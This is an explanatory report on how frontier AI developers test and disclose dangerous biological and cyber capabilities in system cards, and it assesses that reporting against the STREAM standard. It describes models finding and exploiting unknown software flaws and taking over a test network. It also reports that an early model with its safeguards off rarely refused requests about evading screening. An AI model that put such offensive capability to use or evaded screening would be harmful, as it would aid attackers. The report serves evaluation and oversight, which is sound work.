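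Anthropic's equivalent test, CVE Rediscovery, covers 1,829 published vulnerabilities. CVE is a public catalogue of known security flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, as Help Net Security reports, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. Mythos 5.2 therefore found about 150 more flaws, which Anthropic presents as a relative increase of 10.2%. This is also a gain of 8.3 percentage points, or a 44% fall in the number of flaws missed. Readers can calculate all these figures because Anthropic printed both scores and the size of the test.

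With 1,829 flaws, the margin of error on a score near 90% is only about 1.4 points, if the flaws are a fair sample of the kind Anthropic cares about, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain. But the test may not represent Anthropic's wider results. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic says that Mythos 5.2 is roughly on par with Opus 5.5 on its other cyber evaluations. In that announcement, Anthropic described those results briefly without giving figures, though it gave a number for the test on which the new model had improved.

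Saturation affects cyber tests too. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, but 42.4% on ExploitGym, which can still show whether later models improve. Anthropic reports in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on both tests. When two developers use the same test, outsiders can begin to compare their models, if both ran the same version with similar tools and numbers of attempts.

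Developers withhold details of new flaws. When the security firm Irregular tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. One flaw let a malicious app read private data on a popular mobile operating system without permission. Infobae does not name the operating system, and reports that the flaws are going through responsible disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and allows time for a fix.

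AI developers normally withhold details of a software flaw only until the software's maker has fixed it. Outside specialists can then check whether the flaw was as serious as the developer claimed. Nobody can fix a method of making a pathogen more dangerous in this way, so biological details may have to stay secret indefinitely.

Readers can also learn about a model's limits from the number of tasks left unsolved. Infobae reports that no model successfully attacked a fully protected target and that the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI nevertheless rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity, a level it had first assigned to GPT-6 Astra. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), a model with this rating can, given suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across multiple well-protected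 systems without a person directing each step.

OpenAI does not use test scores alone to decide whether a model reaches the Critical level for cyber capabilities. The GPT-6.2 card lists tests used "to inform the assessment" of Critical cyber capabilities, whereas it describes the biology tests as used "to assess" a level. The question first arose in August 2026. OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that internal test results and expert assessments had led it to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra.

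### Google, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says it summarizes its evaluation results in model cards and gives the full results in separate safety reports. Someone who reads only the card will miss some of the published evidence. The November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro covers cybersecurity and the combined chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domain, along with AI research and harmful manipulation.

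Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the policy behind these reports, sets Critical Capability Levels and, in the current version, Tracked Capability Levels. Google also uses alert thresholds, which give early warning that a model may be approaching a critical level. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber. Google has since released newer models, including Gemini 4 Neon, discussed in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, so the Gemini 3 documents do not describe its latest systems.

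Elon Musk's company xAI, which now issues its system cards under the name SpaceXAI, has changed their emphasis. In April 2026, xAI opened its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) by promising to assess the model's safety. The card had separate sections on weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation, each describing the method and results. In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI writes that the primary purpose is to quantify the model's capabilities so that readers can see where it is most useful. The card still covers cyber, knowledge of biology, biological tasks that the model performs as an agent, and refusals of requests about weapons.

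SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* includes several tests that outsiders know. For cyber, it lists CyberGym and HackerBench. For biology and chemistry together, it lists the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of practical troubleshooting questions, and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Readers can use public or widely shared tests to compare a developer's models with its competitors'. However, multiple-choice questions measure what a model knows, and a person trying to build a weapon would also need help with planning and laboratory problems.

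A set of cyber tests can measure the stages of an attack separately. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, described one such set in its November 2025 comparison of developers' safety tests. The set's eight challenges measure skill at reconnaissance, developing tools, using them, and avoiding detection. Results for each skill would show whether a model helps throughout an attack or only at one stage.

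Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines Meta's Safety & Preparedness Report for the model Muse Spark alongside documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Samadi asks whether an outsider can follow each document's argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. When one of those connections is missing, readers get a summary of the company's judgment and can only partly trace how the company reached it.

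The table sets out the tests, scores and levels that four of the developers use.

| Developer and models | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Levels and conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.2 | Team exercise: no report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility; 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model (Opus 5.5: 8.4). Failures of judgment described in words | CVE Rediscovery: 89.6% of 1,829 known flaws (Opus 5.5: 81.3%). Other tests "roughly on par" with Opus 5.5 | CB-2 not reached, by overall judgment |
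| OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra | Bio-Probe, EUREKA-Bench and a simulated laboratory test, among others. Small, mixed changes since GPT-6 Astra | Known Chrome and V8 flaws: 53.5% of attempts (GPT-6 Astra: 31.5%). 15 hardest challenges unsolved. New flaws described without product names | High in biology and chemistry; Critical in cyber |
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | One domain, shared with radiological and nuclear risks | A separate domain with its own alert threshold | Critical Capability Levels; Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold |
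| SpaceXAI: Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | VCT and WMDP (4.5); biological knowledge and agent tasks (4.6) | CyberGym and HackerBench (4.5); cyber also covered in 4.6 | xAI's own Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, as applied to Grok 4.20 |

Anthropic and OpenAI compare these November results only with those of their own earlier models. Readers can see whether a model has improved, but not how it compares with a skilled person, which the human baseline on the older virology questions did show.

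### How developers quote outside testers

OpenAI includes several outside assessments in the GPT-6.2 card, and they do not all agree. thezvi reports that the research group Sequitur found large improvements in biology, while SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found some gains and some losses. Two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats. On cyber, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, placed the model at the frontier, but Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

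Going by the section numbers thezvi gives, OpenAI lists the outside biology tests by Sequitur and SecureBio as additional informational assessments, separate from the tests it used to assess the High and Critical levels. In Sequitur's test, as Turner quotes it, Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and then design a way to check the results. Using harmless organisms lets a company describe such a test openly, but readers then have to judge how far success would carry over to a dangerous one.

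Outside testers sometimes publish their own reports, which can contain much more than the developer's card. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) came out on 2 December, 15 days after the model's release, with a technical report that gives all the benchmark results, methods and limitations. SecureBio found mixed changes and no distinct increase in biological ability, which fits OpenAI's conclusion.

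SecureBio also describes its testing. It got access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and sent its final report on 13 November, four days before release. It tested several versions of the model, including one with no biological safeguards. An early version, with the classifiers turned off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused every request on that test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. Readers can therefore see that the outside test led to a change in the product, and that the model SecureBio first examined differed from the one released.

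After the release, AISI also published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had planted no way in. The institute turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results show what the models can do, not what the public could get from them. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 that were not cut short by a technical fault. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

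AISI reports the number of runs, so a reader can work out how strong the evidence is. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 12 runs in a row. The results therefore show that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on this network most of the time, but not that it always does.

AISI also disclosed that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers had intended, although the models had no login credentials. The test therefore showed that the models could take over the network from a position partly inside it, but not whether they could have broken in from outside. However, AISI believes that its results understate what the models can do. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI's view that their capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared in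 this blog".

Other quotations from outsiders are harder to use. Anthropic says that AISI, METR and a firm called Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, but it attributes one of its more striking cyber claims to an unnamed security firm. According to that firm, every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Readers can't ask the firm which models it tested or how many bugs it confirmed. Help Net Security also quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, who says that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 when searching Firefox for flaws. Others could follow up this claim because Grinstead is named, but without the counts, readers can't tell whether the results went from two bugs to four or from 200 to 400.

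Developers sometimes correct these credits after publication. Two days after releasing the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic added a note that CAIS had contributed to the VCT evaluation. A dated changelog at the front of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card also has a changelog. Without one, two readers could cite different versions of the same card and not know why they disagreed.

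### Anthropic's move from test scores to overall judgment

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it chose safeguards based on whether its tests could rule out a dangerous capability. A model clearly below the relevant threshold could keep the basic protections, but Anthropic applied stronger ones if it could not rule the capability out. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted 36 pages on these severe risks in the 122-page card that Opus 4 shared with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic published another 25 pages on the stronger safeguards.

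In the uplift trial, Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, below the threshold of 2.8. If the control group's score is taken as exact, the printed margin of error allows for an uplift anywhere from 2.0 to 3.0 times. That range includes the threshold, which helps explain why Anthropic did not rely on the 2.53 estimate. The decision already depended heavily on judgment, but under this system outsiders could see the score, the threshold and where the company chose to be more cautious than the score required.

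This method stopped working well as models improved. Several tests had become saturated, and Anthropic already applied the stronger safeguards to every model at least as capable as Opus 4, regardless of its scores. Under version 3 of its policy, which took effect in February 2026, Anthropic began making an overall judgment based on all its evidence. That month's risk report still gave thresholds for some tests, but crossing one no longer determined the judgment.

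Anthropic then relied more on comparisons with earlier models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, concluded overall that the model did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, takes a similar approach to novel weapons. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The executive summary explains that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the company's tests, and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. To check this argument, a reader has to go back to the Mythos 5.1 card to find out what those weaknesses were and why they ruled out CB-2. Two months later, Anthropic used Opus 5.5 as a baseline for Mythos 5.2.

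The same summary also reports cyber results by comparison. Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card, and Anthropic saw no sign that the model could develop novel offensive capabilities. Readers can check the comparison against the scores, but the statement about novel capabilities depends on what Anthropic would have counted as a sign.

Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons. The earlier test was whether a model could significantly help people trying to create such weapons. Version 3.3 of the policy introduced the current test, which is whether a model can stand in for world-leading specialists. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that this is strictly harder to reach, because a model might help a weapons team a great deal without replacing such specialists. He also objects that Anthropic called the change a revision in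 the policy but a clarification in the system card. Anthropic's August risk report lists the updated threshold among the policy changes since the previous report.

The new wording makes a single score less useful. An uplift trial can show that people do 2.5 times better with a model, but it can't easily show that the model has replaced a leading virologist. Anthropic therefore relies more on exercises with experts, whose grades and comments take longer to explain and are harder for outsiders to reproduce. These exercises can reveal weaknesses that a test with fixed answers would miss, such as Mythos 5.2's poor sense of which ideas were new.

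In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic still reports the number of participants, the time limit, the feasibility scores and the estimate of working days, and readers can compare some of these with the results for Opus 5.5. But it no longer states what figure would have changed its decision. In 2025, readers could compare a result of 2.53 with a stated limit of 2.8, but in November 2026 they had no such limit for judging 15 working days or a feasibility score of 3 out of 10. thezvi agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but asks the company to say what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold.

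## How much do the reports leave out when checked against a standard?

thezvi's question to Anthropic, about what result would have changed its decision, corresponds to one of the 28 criteria in STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025. STREAM is a checklist for chemical and biological benchmarks, which are tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks. With it, a reader can go through a system card item by item and record what is missing. It is harder to work out why an item is missing, and whether publishing it could have helped an attacker.

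### How STREAM works

McCaslin and colleagues started from a checklist one of them had written for reports of weapons-related tests. Three of them extended it independently and merged their drafts. They then revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The criteria fall into six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer should report |
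|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The ability and threat that the test addresses; which scores would show that the ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions; answer format; origin of the answer key; who or what graded the answers, how, and with what agreement |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version; active safeguards; prompts, tools and attempts |
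| Model performance | 3 | Main scores; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Human scores and who the people were, or a reason for having none and another comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion; what would have changed it; expected improvement; time staff had to consider the results; disagreements |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, a test graded by people doesn't have to meet the criteria for automated graders.

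For each criterion, a developer gets half a point for meeting the whole minimum requirement and a full point for also supplying all or most of the remaining details. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or a similar measure, and the full point also requires the number of test runs and clearly labelled figures. Scorers apply the criteria to every test in a report, except for the interpretation criteria, which they apply only once. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion.

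Only information in the report itself counts. If a benchmark's original paper gives human scores, a developer gets credit for them only if its own report repeats them. However, a developer can withhold hazardous details without losing credit if its report includes an attestation about them.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for a complete description of a badly designed test, and a high score is no evidence that the model is safe. The first version also covers only benchmarks, so it isn't sufficient for uplift trials or red teaming. This limit matters more now than in 2025, because Anthropic now relies more on exercises with experts. For uplift trials, McCaslin and colleagues provisionally advise developers to describe, among other things, how they recruited participants and what the trial was too small to show.

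### Three system cards from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) used STREAM to score the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These cards were among the most detailed of their time, so the results probably overstate how much the industry discloses.

Two of the three analysts scored most of the tests separately, but only one did the initial scoring for Gemini's. All three then discussed the scores, settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote, and invited the companies to object before finalizing the results. The analysts had all helped write STREAM, the standard they were applying, and the companies had published their cards before it existed.

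STREAM has 23 criteria, counting each set of alternatives as one. For 16 of them, at least one of the three cards met the minimum on some test, and for eight of those 16, a card met the criterion in full. The results for individual tests were much weaker.

| Card | Test | Applicable criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
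| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test, from LAB-Bench | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests, VCT and WMDP | 5 of 19 |

Developers often left out information that a competitor had included. All three cards included a version of VCT, the virology troubleshooting test. Google gave confidence intervals for it but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. A reader needs both to judge whether a model outperformed the experts.

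None of the cards met the minimum for the other seven criteria, which included giving a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic printed thresholds for individual tests, but the STREAM criterion calls for the combination of results that would have led to a higher rating.

Reed and colleagues also show how missing details can change a reader's view of a model. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how capable it was. When the researchers added published human scores to Google's chart, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts took a harder version of VCT.

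In the o3 card, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on VCT, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which each question has one correct choice. When SecureBio tested the models on the version it recommends, which requires selecting every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been saturated. The difference shows that a detail most readers would skip can change the conclusion, but it isn't evidence of concealment, because OpenAI had stated which format it used and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation.

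These scores describe reporting in spring 2025 and cover only three cards. Reed and colleagues thought reporting was becoming more detailed and urged others to score newer cards. At least one of the gaps they found remained in November 2026, when Anthropic did not say what figure would have changed its decision on CB-2.

### Developers that publish little or nothing

Reed and colleagues could not have made a useful comparison with some other companies, which had published no card for their leading models or had included too little about these tests. Two documents from the Future of Life Institute cover more developers. In November 2025 the institute listed the tests that eight companies had disclosed. In July 2026 a panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence available up to 3 June. The risk-assessment grade covers dangerous-capability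 tests, elicitation, uplift trials and outside scrutiny.

| Developer (model in November 2025) | Biology and chemistry tests disclosed | Cyber tests disclosed | Risk-assessment grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | Six, with methods | Yes, with methods | C+ |
| OpenAI (GPT-5) | Five, plus tests by SecureBio | Yes, with methods | C+ |
| Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Three question sets, plus expert assessment | Yes, with methods | C+ |
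| Meta (Llama 4) | Said that it had tested; no methods or scope | Yes, in outline | D+ |
| xAI (Grok 4) | Four benchmarks | Yes | D- |
| DeepSeek (R1) | None mentioned | None mentioned | F |
| Z.ai (GLM-4.6) | None mentioned | None mentioned | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (Qwen3-Max) | None mentioned | None mentioned | F |
| Mistral (not covered) | – | – | F |

The first three companies have been ahead of the rest since at least December, when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in risk-assessment disclosure among xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. But the July panel found that no company, including those three, had run an uplift trial on the flagship model under review.

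A developer may leave out a result because it never ran the test. The institute noted in November that Anthropic had run no chemical tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, either internally or through outsiders. The institute also acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose, and that it has to assume their official reports are truthful.

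Two careful reviews of the same model can also disagree. The November comparison lists human and expert baselines for Gemini 2.5 Pro in biology and chemistry, but Reed and colleagues found no human scores beside the model's benchmark results. The institute may have used a looser definition of a baseline or a different version of the card. STREAM reduces this kind of ambiguity because scorers have to look for the human score itself.

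The research firm SemiAnalysis counted model releases by nine Chinese developers in October 2026. Of 857 releases, 31 (just under 4%) had a published safety result tied to the model. Outsiders can therefore read little about the safety of any particular model, though the developers may have tested more models in private.

Some Chinese testing is run by organisations other than the developers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a safety benchmark that the Chinese research institute CAICT has run since April 2024, with an industry alliance helping to recruit companies. A company could have a model tested there and never mention it at release. But the benchmark's existence doesn't show that anyone tested the other 826 releases.

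Information hazards can't explain why a developer would report nothing at all. Under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, a developer can tell the public what it set out to measure, roughly how it did so and the main finding. Even Meta, in its brief statement about Llama 4, said that tests had taken place, while DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't say whether there had been any.

### Could the missing details help an attacker?

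STREAM's criteria are a useful starting point because McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity specialists and people familiar with the companies' testing, then removed or changed criteria that these experts considered sensitive. The team explicitly lets developers redact or omit hazardous material under six of the 28 remaining criteria, but still expects them to publish something.

| Item | What the developer may withhold | What it should still publish |
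|---|---|---|
| Sample question and answer | Major parts of both | Enough to show how complex the task is |
| Human grading | The full grading instructions | A short description of them, and whether graders knew whose answers they were marking |
| Automated grading | Sensitive parts of the instructions given to the grading model | How the grader judged answers |
| Safeguards during the test | Methods that defeat them, if a third party has seen the details | Which safeguards were on, and whether testers tried to get past them |
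| Elicitation | Sensitive techniques, with an attestation that the work was rigorous | Basic prompting, tools and number of attempts |
| Disagreements | Sensitive information | Whether there were any, and how the developer handled them |

McCaslin and colleagues warn that hazards may also arise under criteria they did not flag. They flagged none of the five commonly missing items below, so each needs its own check for hazards.

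**Number of questions.** Disclosing the length of a test is as harmless as disclosing the size of a trial. Anthropic said in the Opus 4 card that its private test of bioweapons knowledge had 33 questions. A score of 60% on a test of that length would have a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 77%. A developer that used only part of a longer test should also say how it chose the questions. If it chose them by topic, naming the topic carries a small risk of drawing attention to it. The developer could leave out the topic and still say how many questions the full test had and how many it used.

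**Uncertainty.** Publishing a confidence interval is equally harmless, so OpenAI and Anthropic could have included one for VCT, as Google did. The spread of scores across runs is slightly more sensitive because an attacker might learn that a model that usually fails sometimes succeeds, but they can also find that out by asking the model again.

**Grader agreement.** When experts mark open-ended answers, readers need to know whether they agreed. The simple percentage of matching marks can mislead, because some marks match by chance. If two graders each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 82% of them, because both pass 81% and both fail 1%. Cohen's kappa, one of the statistics that STREAM suggests, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two graders with those pass rates agreed on 85% of answers, kappa would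 be only about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement. Publishing kappa would not help an attacker. An account of what the experts disagreed about could be hazardous, for instance if they argued over whether a particular step would work, but the developer could leave that out.

**Model version.** Naming the version tested gives an attacker no new access. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison recorded that four of the eight companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai) ran their final tests on the released version. Under STREAM, a developer that tested an earlier version should also estimate how that version's abilities differed from those of the released model. A company might worry that this would reveal how it trained the model, but a brief description in words is enough.

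**The result that would have changed the conclusion** is the hardest of the five to judge. Publishing this limit alongside the score lets an attacker see how close the model is to being dangerous. The extra risk seems small, though, because developers already announce when they treat a model as having reached a threshold, and Anthropic published both for Opus 4's uplift trial. A developer that was still worried could give the limit to an outside institute before testing, and later publish it or have the institute confirm that the developer had kept to it.

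Reed and colleagues suggest a better explanation for this gap, which is that companies may weigh all the evidence together, making it hard to name a decisive result in advance. In that case the developer never set a figure, so it isn't withholding one. Reed and colleagues would accept an indicative set of results that the company could revise later. This seems a fair compromise, because if a company can't describe any result that would change its mind, readers have little reason to think the tests affected its decision.

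### How much of the gap secrecy explains

The case for secrecy is strongest for the items that all three spring 2025 cards failed to report adequately. Two of the missing items that Reed and colleagues single out, sample questions and detailed elicitation, are among the six for which STREAM allows redaction. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may have feared helping attackers or, with elicitation, revealing something of commercial value. Sample questions can also leak into training data, though publishing one question carries much less risk than publishing the whole test.

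Even for these items, secrecy is a better reason for leaving out details than for leaving out the item entirely. In a 2024 study of biological threats, OpenAI published sample questions with the sensitive parts removed. A developer can also withhold a powerful elicitation prompt and still report, for example, that the model had five attempts and a web search tool.

Secrecy hardly explains why Google left out human scores for Gemini. Reed and colleagues took those scores from published papers, so Google could have repeated them without revealing anything. Secrecy is also unlikely to explain differences between companies, such as when one developer prints a confidence interval for a virology test and another omits it for a version of the same test.

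If hazard were the main cause of missing details, reporting should be much fuller for tests unrelated to weapons, such as those of mathematics or programming. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked about 100,000 published results from 635 benchmarks of all kinds for the basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the prompt template and the limit on answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, the developers had supplied 0.0% of these settings and the outside parties 16.6%.

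Reuel and colleagues drew on a shared database, so some settings may have been lost when contributors entered the results. Their figures also don't show why any particular biology test lacks a detail. But the missing settings include some that STREAM asks for under elicitation, where developers have one of their best safety excuses for withholding details. Developers also leave these settings out of reports on ordinary tests, so safety concerns probably explain only part of the gap in elicitation reporting too.

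The more likely causes are habit, haste and commercial caution. McCaslin and colleagues point out that several teams often produce these reports under intense time pressure to meet a release date set for business reasons. Some figures may be missing because nobody calculated them. That is different from hiding a bad result, but it doesn't excuse the gap, since many of the criteria take only a few sentences to meet. Developers can also report a skipped step, and STREAM gives full credit for a brief explanation of why a developer never checked its automated grader against human experts.

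## How can a reader tell whether the conclusion follows from the evidence shown?

A reader who knows which details a system card lacks can still check whether the printed evidence supports the conclusion. Most of this work needs no training in biology or computer security. It does need patience, because developers often put the claim in an executive summary, the scores many pages later and the caveats later still. The steps are easiest in this order:

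1. Find the exact claim, in the developer's own words: which model, which threshold, and help for whom.
2. Find the result that would have refuted the claim. If the developer names none, work out what it could have been.
3. Check the baseline, the elicitation and the uncertainty behind each score.
4. List what the developer withheld, including anything that it left out without a mark.
5. Ask of each item on that list whether it could reverse the claim, or would only make it more precise.

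The exact wording of a claim matters because similar claims can need different evidence. In 2024, OpenAI rated its model o1-preview a medium risk because it could help trained experts plan an attack. A high rating would have required that the model meaningfully help people with only basic training, and it would have prevented an immediate release under OpenAI's policy at the time. A reader who shortened the medium rating to "o1-preview is not dangerous" would have looked for the wrong evidence, because the claim to test was that the model could not coach a beginner through laboratory work.

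### The result that would have refuted the claim

Developers can't test directly whether a model helps a terrorist, so they use stand-in tests. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a blog post about the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) tests in the o1-preview system card, proposes that a stand-in supports the claim that a model lacks an ability only if the test is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it. The post applies both conditions to each of the three multiple-choice tests OpenAI relied on.

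| Test | o1-preview | Human experts | Clearly easier than coaching a beginner? | Clear failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols) | 81% | About 79%, with internet access | Probably | No |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69.1%, near-final version | Not given | Possibly | Nobody outside can tell |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning work with DNA) | 39.4%, near-final version | 60%, with specialist software | Probably not | A real gap, though well above the 20% from guessing |

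The model fell well short of the experts only in the last row, and that test was the least relevant. Its makers designed it to show whether models could assist professional biologists, who take 10 to 60 minutes to answer each question. A model could fail it and still be a good coach for a beginner. OpenAI may have been right that o1-preview could not replace hands-on laboratory skill, but these scores did not establish that. The post also credits OpenAI with publishing enough to make the criticism possible.

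The same rule explains why a low score is more informative than a high one. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) looked at the biological tests of eight developers and concluded that a low benchmark score is a good sign that the model adds little risk, while a high score is highly ambiguous. A model that can't answer written questions about a failed experiment probably can't guide anyone through one. But a model that answers them all has dealt with only one of the obstacles, because making a weapon also takes manual skills learned by practice and a well-equipped laboratory, which is hard to assemble unnoticed. Benchmarks cover little of this.

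A high score is more worrying on some tests than on others. Ho and Berg consider VCT, the virology troubleshooting test, more informative than LAB-Bench or WMDP because its questions draw on practical knowledge that virologists rarely write down. ProtocolQA, part of LAB-Bench, tests whether models can spot errors that its makers inserted into published protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

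From the benchmark scores available in June 2025, Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They also thought Anthropic was largely justified in putting stronger protections on Claude Opus 4, since nobody could rule the danger out. Both conclusions are reasonable because high scores don't settle whether a model is dangerous. As models improve, benchmarks give less and less support to a developer's claim that a threshold was "not crossed", so the developer needs other evidence.

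Even a published threshold needs checking, because it may be impossible to reach. In its uplift trial for Opus 4, Anthropic set a threshold of five times the control group's score for "significant additional risk", as well as the threshold of 2.8 times. The control group scored 25%, so five times would be 125%. Ho and Berg point out that this makes sense only if scores could go above 100%, and Anthropic did not give the range. If 100% was the maximum, the largest possible uplift was four times. The lower threshold required a score of 70%, which was possible in principle.

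### Baseline, elicitation and uncertainty

A human baseline depends on who took the test, what resources they could use and how they had to answer. On VCT, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* gives an average human baseline of 40% for virology questions from the same source, largely because OpenAI used an easier single-choice format. A reader who compared a model's score in one format with the human score from the other would badly misjudge how the model compares with experts. SecureBio adds that its experts often answer only some of a test's questions, so the human and model averages may cover different questions.

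Poor elicitation nearly always pushes scores down. That makes it a bigger problem for a developer that claims a model is safe than for one that has already switched on its safeguards. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety work of AI companies, collects cases in which the size of the effect became visible:

- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, from single attempts. When it later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.
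- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and on one set the score rose from 5% to 100%.
- Anthropic measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on part of a research benchmark where METR had earlier got 0.51, though Anthropic cautioned that the two scores were not directly comparable.

Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, because outsiders rarely see enough to do a systematic comparison. They show that a reader can't assume the error is small, but not that the typical score is too low by a factor of two or five. He thinks Meta's model did lack dangerous cyber abilities, which would mean Meta reached a correct conclusion from tests that could not support it.

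Uncertainty is the easiest of these to check, because a reader needs only a calculator once the developer has given the number of questions. In an invented example, a developer asks a model 30 questions about laboratory problems, and the model gets 18 (60%) right. Experts averaged 65% on the same questions, so the developer writes that the model is below expert level.

The standard error of the score is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 30, or about 8.9 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of about 42% to 78%. The Wilson method, which works better for small samples, gives about 42% to 75%. Both ranges include 65% and scores well above it.

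If the model's true success rate were 65%, the same as the experts', it would still get 18 or fewer questions right about 35% of the time. If its true rate were 70%, better than the experts, it would do so about 16% of the time. So the developer has not shown that the model is worse than the experts. The model would have to score the same 60% on about 370 questions before the 95% interval excluded 65%. Even that calculation treats the experts' average as exact, but the average comes from a small group of people and has its own error.

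A score of 18 out of 30 supports the claim "we did not find that it matched experts", but it is not enough to conclude that "it is below experts". The model may well be worse than the experts, and 60% is the best single estimate of its ability, so this does not show that the developer said anything false.

### OpenAI's o3

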